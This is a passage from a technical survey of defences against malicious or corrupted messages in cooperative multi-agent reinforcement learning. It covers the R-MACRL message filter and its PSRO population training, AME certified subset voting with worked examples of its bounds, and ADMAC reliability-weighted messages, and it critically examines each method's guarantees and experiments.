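| Traffic task | Clean success | Under attack | Attack and filter | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.68% | 96.41 ± 1.38% | 73% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.75 ± 7.29% | 93.23 ± 8.11% | 73% |

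*Margins are 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds. The last column is arithmetic on the averages.*

On the easy task, the attack lowered performance by 12.7 percentage points, and the filter restored 9.21 of them. The intervals with and without the filter don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because the share of the loss recovered could be anywhere from about 39% to 88% if we use the least and most favourable ends of both intervals.

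The hard task doesn't support that conclusion, because even the drop under attack could be due to chance. The interval with the filter is wider still and extends above 100%. The two 73% shares match by coincidence and don't indicate a typical recovery rate. Xue and colleagues also don't report how TarMAC cars perform without messages, so a defender can't tell how much better the filter is than switching the channel off.

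The NDQ experiments used two StarCraft tasks. In one, three Banelings, units that explode on contact, attack a Hydralisk while a Medivac heals it. The three together can only just destroy it, so they have to strike at about the same time. In the other, an Overseer finds four enemy Reapers and has to tell two Roaches where they are. The filter raised win rates under attack to around 60% in the Baneling task and 55% in the Overseer task.

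The malicious agent was chosen at random, which matters a great deal in the second task because only the Overseer knows the enemy's position. If the Overseer is malicious, the reconstructor has to recover that position from a false message, whereas a Roach has much less to report. A defender should test these cases separately.

In one example from the Baneling task, a false message changed an honest agent's preferred action. The filter's rebuilt message was close enough to the original to change it back.

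These attackers were a fairly easy test for the filter because they had learned their messages without one in place. In Mitchell and colleagues' image task, even a simple limit on message magnitude detected such a sender.

### Removing one stage at a time

Xue and colleagues also replaced each stage in turn with a random substitute, on one task for each communication method. The team hardly recovered when they used random messages in place of the reconstructor's output. The defence also did poorly when they replaced the detector with a random choice of one agent whose message to rebuild. They concluded that both stages are critical.

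The tests don't fully support that conclusion. The first test replaces flagged messages with random ones, which can do harm of their own, so it doesn't show that rebuilding a flagged message is better than deleting it. The second test leaves out the option of rebuilding every message. That might work nearly as well, since the reconstructor learns to leave honest messages alone, and it would make the detector unnecessary. Both comparisons are worth running before adopting this filter, because either could lead to a simpler defence.

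### Two attackers

In the StarCraft tasks with four agents, two of them malicious, the filter again restored the team's coordination, though training took many more steps.

The detector examines each message separately, so the filter does not need a majority of honest agents. Two attackers would gain nothing by sending messages that describe the same false scene, whereas a filter that compares neighbours' messages could mistake their agreement for evidence of honesty. However, examining messages separately also means that the filter cannot use the evidence that honest neighbours could provide.

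### Retraining the attacker

In the results so far, the attacker had stopped learning before the filter existed. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and trained the attacker again. The predators' return fell by around 30% in the game without a penalty for failed catches and by around 20% in the game with the penalty. The win rate in NDQ also dropped significantly.

The original attacks cut the predators' return by 40% and 33%. If the filtered teams started near their clean returns of about 38 and 30, the new attacks reduced these to roughly 27 and 24, compared with 23 and 20 for the teams without a filter. The filter may therefore still help somewhat against an adaptive attacker. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the first attackers stopped training at preset thresholds and the later ones might have improved with more steps.

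Much of the failure comes from the labels, which trained the detector to separate honest messages from those of one particular attacker. That is easier than recognising false messages in general. A retrained attacker can look for harmful messages that the detector misses or that the reconstructor repairs badly.

A defender could train a new filter against the new attacker, but the attacker could then adapt again. The new filter might also no longer stop the first attack.

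### Attack and defence as a game

To break this cycle, Xue and colleagues treat attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game. The defender's payoff is the team's expected return and the attacker's is its negative. With $\zeta$ for the filter and $\xi$ for the attacker's policy, the defender's goal is

$$\max_{\zeta}\, \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi, \zeta\Big],$$

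the highest return that the team can secure against the attacker that hurts it most. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone. Each strategy can be a mixture. The defender then picks one of several filters at random, so that an attacker can't tailor its messages to a single one.

Nobody can list every possible filter and attacker. Xue and colleagues' method, R-MACRL, therefore builds up a small collection of each with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed PSRO from an older procedure called double oracle. One iteration has four steps:

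1. Play every filter against every attacker and record the average return in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives a mixture of filters and a mixture of attackers.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers. In each training episode, the side that isn't learning draws one policy from its mixture.
4. Add both to the collections and fill in the new row and column.

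The procedure stops when training finds nothing new or after a set number of iterations.

In an invented example, the defender starts with filters D1 and D2 and the attacker with policies A1 and A2. The entries are team returns.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 38 | 20 |
| D2 | 26 | 32 |

If the defender always used D1, the attacker would choose A2 and the team's return would be 20. Always using D2 guarantees at least 26. Using D1 a quarter of the time and D2 otherwise raises the guaranteed average to 29, because the average return is $0.25 \times 38 + 0.75 \times 26 = 29$ against A1 and $0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 32 = 29$ against A2. No other mixture guarantees more. The attacker's best mixture uses A1 and A2 equally often, which limits the team to an average return of 29 whichever filter the defender uses.

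Next, each side trains a new policy against the other's mixture. The new attacker, A3, reduces the return to 26 against D1 and 22 against D2, or 23 on average against the defender's mixture. The new filter, D3, gets a return of 34 against A1 and 30 against A2, or 32 on average against the attacker's mixture. The defender has not yet tested D3 against A3, so it runs them against each other and measures a return of 24.

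| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 38 | 20 | 26 |
| D2 | 26 | 32 | 22 |
| D3 | 34 | 30 | 24 |

The best mixture of filters now uses D1 and D3 each half the time. It scores 36 against A1 and 25 against both A2 and A3. The attacker's best reply is to use A2 one time in six and A3 the rest. D2 and A1 stay in the table, but the mixtures no longer use them.

The team's secured return has fallen from 29 to 25, although the defence has improved. The earlier figure was too high because the table contained no attacker like A3, which would have reduced the old mixture's return to 23.

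### What the population adds

Xue and colleagues compared the mixture from R-MACRL with a single filter trained in the ordinary way.

| Method and task | Malicious agents | Single filter | R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 1 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet, penalty | 1 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
| TarMAC, easy | 1 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
| TarMAC, hard | 1 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
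| NDQ, three Banelings | 1 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 1 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |
| NDQ, four Banelings | 2 | 15.50 ± 0.29 | 15.86 ± 0.08 |
| NDQ, Overseer and three Roaches | 2 | 17.03 ± 0.53 | 18.39 ± 0.80 |

*Expected team return; higher is better.*

R-MACRL did better in every row, and with one malicious agent the intervals never overlap. On CommNet, the gain is about 2.5% without the penalty (roughly a tenth of the reward for one catch) and 11% with it (roughly a third).

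The gains are harder to interpret because Xue and colleagues don't specify which attackers each defender faced when they measured these returns. Both CommNet figures for the single filter are also higher than the clean returns of about 38 and 30 that the earlier percentages imply. Undoing an attack perfectly would only restore the team's clean return, so the two experiments may have measured return differently.

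Tests with two malicious agents in the original three-agent teams raise more doubts. With the single filter, the CommNet team earned 41.25 without the penalty and 35.27 with it, more than it had earned with one malicious agent. A second attacker can always send honest messages, so the worst case with two attackers can't be milder than with one. Either the trained attackers did much less damage than the worst possible attack, or the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

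R-MACRL also trains many more policies than the ordinary method. Some of its gain may come from the extra training and the wider range of attacks rather than from the game-solving step. It would be fairer to compare R-MACRL with a single filter given the same amount of computing and trained against several attackers. A later section covers training the team's own policies against a population of attackers.

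### Why a finite population gives no guarantee

A mixture that solves the table is the best reply to the attackers in it. Those attackers are a subset of all possible ones, so even with exact entries, the worst-case return calculated from the table can be too high but not too low. In the example, it was too high by at least 6. Reinforcement learning may also fail to find a harmful attacker, and a failed search looks the same as convergence.

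In a game with finitely many strategies, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, though it may have to add every strategy first. R-MACRL computes its mixtures only from the payoffs already in the table. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any rule of this kind, there are games of any size in which the procedure adds every strategy before it reaches equilibrium, or never reaches one. An attacker that can send any vector of real numbers has infinitely many strategies, so the procedure cannot add them all.

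Stopping double oracle early can even increase exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies per player in which exploitability rises from 2 to 4 after one iteration. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), it can rise without limit before convergence.

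McAleer and colleagues propose fixing this by choosing each side's mixture against every possible opponent, instead of only those in the table. In their example, this lowers exploitability to 4/3. If the best replies are exact, exploitability never rises from one iteration to the next. This guarantee doesn't hold when reinforcement learning approximates the replies, but the method still did well in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues go further by generating several candidate policies and adding the one that most reduces the estimated exploitability of the whole collection. Both papers study general two-player games rather than message attacks, but a defender could use either method in place of ordinary PSRO.

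Lanctot and colleagues had warned that a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures may do badly in situations those mixtures never reach. In the example, A1 is no longer in the attacker's mixture, so the next filter would not train against it. Lanctot and colleagues address this by giving every policy in the collection a minimum probability.

The most informative test for a team that has to rely on R-MACRL would be to freeze the final mixture of filters and train a new attacker against it. Xue and colleagues ran this test on the single filter and exposed its weakness, but they report no such test for the mixture. Even a good result would show only that one search had failed to find a better attack, while a certificate would also have to cover attackers that nobody has trained.

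### In what sense the method is general

Xue and colleagues applied the same design to three quite different communication methods without changing the teams' policies. The filter only needs access to the messages before they are aggregated, so it could be added to many other systems. It is more general in this respect than the Gaussian-process filter, which requires a particular kind of message.

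The trained filters are specialized. Each one learned from one team's messages and from attackers trained against that team, and the experiments never tested a filter on another team. The retraining test also showed that a single filter does poorly against attacks it wasn't trained on. A defender can reuse the training procedure on a new system, but has to repeat the training each time.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, criticise R-MACRL and several later defences because such methods typically add stages to communication, which increases the computation needed for both training and deployment. For R-MACRL's filter, most of that computation is in training. Running two small networks on each message takes little computation, but every PSRO iteration trains a new attacker and a new filter, and going from $k$ policies on each side to $k+1$ adds $2k+1$ pairings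 to measure. If the team's communication policy changes later, its messages may change too, and the defender may have to repeat the training.

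## Voting over subsets of messages, with a guarantee

The single filter of Xue and colleagues did much worse once its attacker retrained, and training more filters could not rule out a better attack. In 2022 Sun and colleagues proposed the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a defence that comes with a proof. The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*.

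In AME, the receiver works out what it would do given each of many small subsets of its messages, then takes the action that most subsets support. It doesn't try to identify false messages, but if few enough messages are corrupted, they can't control which action it takes.

### How the vote works

In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives up to $N-1$ messages. The designer chooses a subset size $k$. During training, which involves no attacker, the agent draws $k$ of its messages at random at each step. It learns a policy $\hat\pi$ that chooses an action based on the agent's history $\tau$ and those $k$ messages. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train this policy.

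In deployment, the agent runs $\hat\pi$ on every possible subset of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, each subset $S$ casts one vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes:

$$\tilde\pi(\tau, \mathbf{m}) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{S:\,|S|=k} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi(\tau, \mathbf{m}_S) = a\big].$$

If the action is continuous, such as an acceleration, the agent takes the median of the proposed values, separately for each coordinate.

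AME requires training only one network. A team of nine with $k=2$ has 28 subsets, so each agent runs its network 28 times per step, which takes little compute if the network is small. AME combines actions, whereas the median that Mitchell and colleagues tested combined the messages themselves, entry by entry. The meaning of AME's vote therefore doesn't depend on how the messages are encoded.

### How many corrupted messages it can withstand

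At each step, the attacker can replace up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages with anything the channel allows. It may know the victim's policy, coordinate the false messages and choose different messages to corrupt at every step. The victim doesn't know which messages are false.

A subset is clean if it contains no corrupted message. There are $\binom{N-1}{k}$ subsets in total, of which $\binom{N-1-C}{k}$ are clean. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of them to be clean:

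$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With nine agents, two corrupted messages and $k=2$, the six honest messages form 15 clean subsets out of 28. If the attacker pushes the values from all 13 contaminated subsets above every clean value, the 15 clean values come first in ascending order. The median of the 28 values is the average of the 14th and 15th, which are both clean. The same holds if the attacker pushes its values below every clean value. The attacker can therefore move the median only within the range of the clean values.

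For discrete actions, the condition concerns the number of votes for the winner, $u_{\max}$:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of contaminated subsets. If the winner has more votes than that, at least one clean subset must have voted for it. In the example, the winner needs more than 13 votes.

The table gives the numbers for a team of nine.

| Corrupted messages | $k$ | Clean subsets | All subsets | Median condition | Votes needed for a discrete action |
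|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35 | 56 | Holds | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 35 | 70 | Fails | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Holds | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | Holds | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 56 | Fails | 37 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 | Holds | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 28 | Fails | 19 |

A larger $k$ gives each vote more information but makes a subset more likely to contain a false message. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the median condition for the number of corrupted messages the team expects. When $k = N-1$, there is only one subset, so the agent has no defence.

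With $k=1$, the median condition becomes $N-1-C > (N-1)/2$, or

$$C < \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

The method therefore always needs a majority of the messages to be uncorrupted, and a larger $k$ usually requires a larger majority. The team of three predators is too small, because each predator receives only two messages and $C$ would have to be below 1. The smallest team that AME can protect has four agents, with $k=1$ and one corrupted message among the three that each agent receives.

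Sun and colleagues argue that an honest majority is realistic because an attacker needs resources to take over each channel and hardware failures usually affect only some of them. This is plausible for separate radio links but less convincing for a team whose members all run the same software, since a flaw that lets an attacker into one agent probably lets it into the others. An agent that can hear only nearby teammates must also apply the limit on corrupted messages to those it receives, which may be far fewer than $N-1$. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises defences that assume a limited number of corrupted channels, because this assumption restricts their use in complex settings. A later section covers certificates that limit the size of each change to a message.

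### What counts as a benign action

When the vote condition holds, the agent provably takes a "benign" action, whatever the attacker sends. Sun and colleagues define an action as benign if $\hat\pi$ would choose it for at least one subset of the original messages, before any attack.

The certificate doesn't mean that the action is safe, or that most honest messages support it. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean subsets vote to go left and two vote to go right. If the attacker makes all 13 contaminated subsets vote right, right wins by 15 to 13. The winner has more than 13 votes, so the certificate holds even though the attacker has reversed the clean subsets' decision.

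The attacker may also be able to prevent the condition from holding. If 13 clean subsets vote left and the other two each choose something else, the attacker can give 13 votes to a harmful action and tie with left. The agent can detect this by counting the votes, since no action has 14. To rule this out in advance with $k=2$, at least 14 of the 15 clean subsets have to agree. With $k=1$, three of the six honest messages are enough, so a team that uses discrete actions and considers an attack a real threat may want a smaller $k$ than recommended.

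Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several values of $k$ and switching between them at run time, but their advice on how to switch is inconsistent. In one place they recommend a smaller $k$ when the team needs more robustness, and in another a larger $k$ when the winning action has too few votes. Putting more messages in each subset may help honest votes agree, but it also raises the number of votes needed. With two corrupted messages and $k=3$, an action needs 37 votes but only 20 subsets contain no corrupted message, so the attacker can always prevent certification. A smaller $k$, or a policy that ignores messages, is the better fallback during an attack.

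For continuous actions, the certificate guarantees that each coordinate of the chosen action lies between that coordinate's lowest and highest values among benign actions. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car for which some subsets produce a speed of 40 miles per hour and others 50, and any speed in between is also safe.

The guaranteed range gives less protection for steering. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and eight clean subsets propose steering left (−1) while seven propose steering right (+1). If the attacker makes its 13 subsets propose 0, the middle two values, the 14th and 15th, are both 0. The agent then drives into the obstacle even though every clean subset proposed steering around it, because 0 lies within the guaranteed range. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action in this range can be unsafe in extreme cases. Designers can reduce the risk by using discrete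 actions wherever a value between two safe actions may be unsafe.

### What the guarantee says about the return

The reward certificate for discrete actions compares two minimums. If the vote condition and the median condition hold at every step, then

$$\min\, r(\tilde\pi \text{ under attack}) \;\ge\; \min\, r(\hat\pi \text{ with random subsets, no attack}),$$

where $r$ is the discounted return of an episode. The other agents' policies are fixed. The proof is short. Each action the agent takes under attack is one that $\hat\pi$ could have taken after drawing some honest subset. The whole attacked episode could therefore have happened without an attack, if the agent had drawn those subsets. The argument uses only the vote condition, although the formal statement assumes both.

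The right-hand side is the return in the worst possible episode, not the average return. If $\hat\pi$ earns −20 on average and −90 in its worst episode, the certificate guarantees only a return of at least −90. The theorem doesn't prove Sun and colleagues' claim that an attack within the limit "cannot drop the reward of any agent trained with AME". It also doesn't show that the two returns are approximately equal, which is how their poster for the workshop version, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, describes them.

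They also suggest estimating the minimum from episodes played during training. This estimate will usually be too high, because the lowest return in a sample can't be below the true minimum and may be well above it. In an episode of 200 steps, an attacker might be able to steer the agent through the worst sequence of benign actions, which random draws would almost never produce.

For continuous actions, the certificate uses the average return but subtracts a penalty. Let $V^{\hat\pi}(s)$ be the expected return of $\hat\pi$ from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_\nu(s)$ that of the voting agent under attack $\nu$. If the median condition holds,

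$$V^{\hat\pi}(s) - \min_\nu \tilde V_\nu(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_P V_{\max}\big).$$

The right-hand side is the penalty, where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the guaranteed range, over all states, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of an expected return. $\epsilon_P$ measures how differently two such actions can affect the next state. It is the largest value of $\int |P(s' \mid s, a_1) - P(s' \mid s, a_2)|\, ds'$, which is 0 if the actions have identical effects and 2 if they never lead to the same state.

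The proof bounds the gap between the two returns by the most that one step can add to it, plus $\gamma$ times the same gap from the next step on. Solving for the gap gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

This bound is often too loose to be informative. In a deterministic simulator, two slightly different accelerations put the agent in two slightly different places, so $\epsilon_P$ is 2, however close those places are. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is then at least $198\,V_{\max}$, although two expected returns can't differ by more than $2V_{\max}$. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.02. A smooth system without noise can have the largest possible $\epsilon_P$, although Sun and colleagues interpret a small $\epsilon_P$ as a sign of smooth dynamics. For most robots, the useful part of the continuous guarantee is therefore the limit on each action, not the bound on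 the return.

### Sampling subsets in large teams

The number of subsets grows quickly, reaching 118,755 with 30 agents, three corrupted messages and $k=5$, the largest value that satisfies the median condition. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a version that votes over $D$ subsets drawn at random without replacement. The guarantee then holds with a probability that depends on the draw.

With $n_1$ subsets in total and $n_2$ of them clean, the probability that clean subsets form a strict majority of the sample is

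$$p_D = \sum_{j=\lfloor D/2\rfloor+1}^{D} \frac{\binom{n_2}{j}\binom{n_1-n_2}{D-j}}{\binom{n_1}{D}}.$$

This is the probability that the continuous certificate holds at one step. In the example with 15 clean subsets out of 28, it is 54% for one sampled subset, 57% for five and 86% for 25. It drops to 72% for 26 because an even number of subsets can split equally. $D$ should therefore be odd.

For discrete actions, the guarantee can be much stronger when the sampled subsets agree. The certificate fails only if every vote for the winning action comes from a contaminated subset. If ten sampled subsets all vote for the same action, all ten would have to be contaminated, and the chance of drawing ten such subsets is about 1 in 46,000.

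These probabilities are for a single step. At 86% per step, the guarantee has practically no chance of holding throughout a 200-step episode. Sun and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier subset-voting defence for image classifiers, and it also applies to their own sampled version. Errors also add up across agents. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which certifies teams by adding random noise, notes that if each of $N$ certificates fails with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as $N\alpha$. It suggests testing each agent at the stricter level $\alpha/N$.

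Using a smaller $k$ is often a better way to reduce computation than sampling. In the team of 30, $k=2$ gives only 406 subsets, 80% of them clean, so the agent can evaluate them all and keep the full guarantee, but each vote then uses two messages instead of five.

### Tests with messages written by hand

Two of the three tasks that Sun and colleagues used have fixed communication protocols. The first is FoodCollector, the food game described earlier, in which nine agents move around a plane with poison and a large obstacle. An agent loses 0.5 at every step until it finds its food, so one that never finds it loses 100 over a 200-step episode. An agent also loses another 1 for touching poison. When an agent's short-range sensors detect food of another agent's colour, it sends that agent its own position and its distance from the food. Each agent keeps the latest message from each of the other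 eight. Agents can affect one another only through messages, so the tests measure the victim's reward and not the team's.

Besides the random attacker described earlier, Sun and colleagues used PPO to train an attacker whose reward was the negative of the victim's. They regard the trained attacker as the worst case because the best possible attack is the solution to this learning problem. But training only approximates that solution, and each attacker based its messages on its own observations, without seeing the honest messages it had to outweigh.

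The team trained without a defence lost a great deal of reward under attack. Against strong trained attackers, it sometimes did worse than an agent that never communicates. AME with $k=2$ earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted messages as with none. This result matches the theory and held for both discrete and continuous movement.

In InventoryManager, the stock-keeping task, ten distributors serve 300 buyers. At each of 50 steps, every buyer asks a random distributor for a product, and each distributor incurs a penalty for the mismatch between its stock and the demand. Each message reports the sender's demand for three products. Here too, AME kept its reward with up to two corrupted messages.

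This task suits voting unusually well. Each distributor sees about 30 buyers drawn from the same underlying demand. If a third of buyers want a product, the share one distributor sees typically differs from the true share by about nine percentage points, so any two honest reports are a fair substitute for all nine. The trained attacker was also weaker than the threat model allows, because its false figures had to add up to the demand it had seen. One of the simpler attacks swapped the figures for the most and least popular products, and another mirrored every figure around the average.

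Sun and colleagues compared AME with adversarial training, in which the agent and a pair of attackers take turns learning. In FoodCollector, the sides alternated for ten rounds of 200 training epochs each, but the trained team was no more robust than one without a defence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent struggled because there were many agents, it didn't know which channels were corrupted, and the false messages could differ greatly from the true ones. Eight senders allow 28 possible corrupted pairs, which supports the second explanation.

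The failure doesn't seem to be general. Yu and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in teams of five, and found that it helped under strong attacks and slowed the team only slightly when there was no attack.

### Learned messages and results beyond the limit

Only the third task uses learned communication. Nine agents classify a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each agent sees a five-by-five patch, and over five steps the agents move around the image and exchange learned vectors of 32 numbers. Trained attackers made both the undefended and the adversarially trained teams much less accurate, while AME stayed accurate.

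The teams also coped with more corrupted messages than the theory covers. With $k=2$, the guarantee holds for at most two corrupted messages, but AME still beat the other methods in all three tasks with three corrupted. In the digit task, it remained accurate even when six of the eight messages were random. Only one of the 28 subsets was then clean, and 15 contained only random messages, so a majority of clean subsets can't explain this result. More likely, the random messages don't all favor the same wrong answer, so their effects partly cancel, and the agents' own views of the image account for the rest of the accuracy.

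Another result suggests that voting isn't the only source of protection. In FoodCollector, AME remained far more robust than the undefended team even with $D=1$, when the agent acts on one random pair of messages and there is no vote. With two corrupted messages, that pair is clean at 54% of steps. The agent may benefit from reading fewer messages and from changing which ones it reads, so that no attacker can mislead it at every step. The full vote did better than $D=1$, but comparing AME with an undefended team attributes the whole difference to voting. The same policy $\hat\pi$ with one random subset would be a fairer baseline for the vote.

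The guarantee also may not cover learned communication. The proofs assume that the agent's history $\tau$ contains no false information, which is reasonable when messages report only what the sender has just seen. In the digit task, however, each agent feeds the average of its incoming messages into two memory networks, one for its actions and one for its outgoing messages. Voting on the action doesn't remove a false message from either memory, so an honest agent can pass on its effects at the next step. Such agents were robust in experiments, but the certificate for the return doesn't apply to them unless the designer also keeps false messages out of memory.

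### A danger that only one agent sees

Sun and colleagues base AME on the idea that honest messages usually overlap and suggest similar decisions, but sometimes they don't. Suppose no attacker is present and one member of a team of nine, a scout, sees that the bridge ahead has collapsed. With $k=2$, a teammate considers 28 subsets of messages, and only seven include the scout's warning. If the other 21 vote to cross, the teammate crosses.

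The certificate holds here because 21 votes exceed the 13 required. Crossing is benign by definition because $\hat\pi$ would choose it given a subset of true messages.

Changing $k$ can't solve this problem. Each message appears in a share $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets, and the median condition requires this share to be below one half to guarantee protection against even one false message. Whenever this guarantee holds, the subsets containing a lone honest warning are therefore also a minority. The warning can still win a discrete vote if the other 21 subsets split among several actions, but the designer can't count on this.

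If two agents see the collapsed bridge, 13 of the 28 subsets contain at least one of their warnings, which is just short of a majority. If three agents see it, 18 subsets do. A defender can therefore check whether AME suits a task by counting how many agents normally observe each important kind of event at the same time.

The vote can do worse than the policy it is built from. During training, an agent draws the scout's message at a quarter of the steps. If the scout repeats its warning for ten steps, the agent has a 94% chance of reading it at least once. The voting agent reads the warning at all ten steps, but the subsets that contain it may be outvoted every time. Designers should therefore measure clean performance with the vote switched on, because the training return may overestimate it.

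Sun and colleagues propose regaining some of the lost information by removing suspicious messages before the vote. They train a policy with $k=1$ and calculate how far the action suggested by each message is from the median. In a test with two hacked and six honest senders, the hacked senders' messages deviated more on average over twenty episodes. Removing one false message from the team of 30 would raise the largest permitted $k$ from 5 to 8. But if the agent removes an honest message instead, three false ones remain among 28, and with $k=8$ only about 35% of subsets are clean. The scout's message would also deviate from the median, so this detector may remove the most valuable message.

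Yu and colleagues found evidence of this weakness when they compared AME with their own method in 2023. They used teams of five agents in a version of FoodCollector with fixed messages and in two games with learned messages. AME gave some protection but performed poorly when there was no attack. The researchers blamed its reliance on consensus, which stops agents from using information that only one of them has. Treasure Hunt, one of the games, depends on such information because each agent knows only where its own treasure is and needs the others to collect it.

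Teams of five are also a hard case for AME. Each agent receives four messages, so with one corrupted message the median condition holds only if $k=1$. The attacks were also not held to the limit on corrupted messages, because they altered each message with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.3, two or more of an agent's four messages are false at about 35% of steps. This may have reduced AME's robustness in the comparison, but it can't explain the poor performance when no messages were corrupted.

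## Giving doubtful messages less weight

AME's vote counts every message equally, however odd it looks to the receiver. A receiver can instead estimate how far to rely on each message and weight it accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues computed such weights from neighbours' positions. Where positions are unknown or agents' views don't overlap, the receiver needs other evidence, such as its own past observations or the sender's recent messages.

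Weighting messages by relevance doesn't discount doubtful ones. T2MAC, for example, chooses its links by strength and relevance, but according to *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, the team still comes to depend on a few channels and can collapse if those channels fail.

### Splitting the decision by message

Most receivers mix their messages in a nonlinear network, so nobody can tell how much a single message contributed to the action. Yu and colleagues avoid this in Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. An ADMAC receiver gives each available action a score based on its own observations, and then a further score for each message. The total is

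$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_M(o_i, m_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the receiver's memory of its past observations, $o_i$ its current observation and $w_i(m_j)$ a weight between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the total scores into action probabilities.

In an invented example, a receiver chooses between left and right after getting three messages.

| Source | Score for left | Score for right | Weight | Weighted left | Weighted right |
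|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0 |
| Message 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Message 3 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.3 | 4.0 | | 2.12 | 0.40 |

Without weights, the receiver goes right with a probability of 85%. With them, it goes left with a probability of 85%.

Yu and colleagues prove that lowering a message's weight always makes the action it scores highest less likely, and the action it scores lowest more likely. The proof doesn't limit how much a message can influence the decision at a given weight. If message 3 gave right a score of 30, it would still add 3 at a weight of 0.1, enough to give right the highest total. Entries of ADMAC messages lie between −1 and 1, so a receiver should at least reject anything outside that range.

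In this design, only observations update the memory $h_i$, so a false message can't stay there and mislead the agent later, as it could in the digit task of Sun and colleagues. For the same reason, the receiver forgets a true message after one step unless the sender repeats it.

### Learning which messages to doubt

A second network, the reliability estimator, sets the weights. For each message, it takes as input the message, the receiver's memory and the receiver's current observation. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a message gives the target's position as (1,1), but the receiver's memory shows that it has already searched there and found nothing, which is enough to cast doubt on the message.

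The team first learns its policies and messages without any attack, with all weights set to 1. The trained team then plays further episodes, in which the defender replaces some messages with random vectors and shifts others along the gradient that most reduces the chance of the best action. These episodes yield about 300,000 labelled examples. Finally, the estimator learns to predict the labels.

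A label records whether a message is useful, which can differ from whether it is true. The "best action" is the one the receiver would most likely have chosen if nobody had changed any messages. A message is labelled reliable if it scores this action above its average score across all actions. Suppose an attacker wrote message 3 in the table and the original favoured left. Left is then the best action, and message 3 scores it at 0, below its average of 2, so it is labelled unreliable. Some altered messages are labelled reliable because they happen to favour the best action, and some unaltered ones are labelled unreliable.

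The defender therefore needs a simulator, the team's parameters and a set of attacks to train on. The estimator learns from examples of corruption, as the filter of Xue and colleagues does, but it also uses the receiver's own evidence, which that filter does not use.

### How ADMAC performed

In the comparison with AME, Yu and colleagues measured how many steps a team of five needed to finish each of three tasks. In FoodCollector, agents on a field one unit wide see targets within 0.2 units. In a predator game on a ten-by-ten grid, agents that see only one cell around them have to reach stationary prey. In Treasure Hunt, each agent has to guide the others to its own treasure.

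Each message had a set probability of being attacked in one of four ways:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each entry.
- The most harmful of ten random messages.
- One gradient step that moves every entry by 1.
- Five gradient steps of 0.3 each.

The comparison also included adversarial training and TarMAC without a defence. ADMAC performed best overall, and in the predator game it beat TarMAC even without an attack. The results come from five trained models and 500 episodes per setting. The paper plots them but gives no table of scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

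In a further test with 30% of messages attacked, splitting the decision by message without estimating reliability gave only a little protection. Adding the estimator gave much more, and an estimator that always predicted the label correctly did better still. The labels therefore seem well chosen, and most further improvement would probably come from a better estimator.

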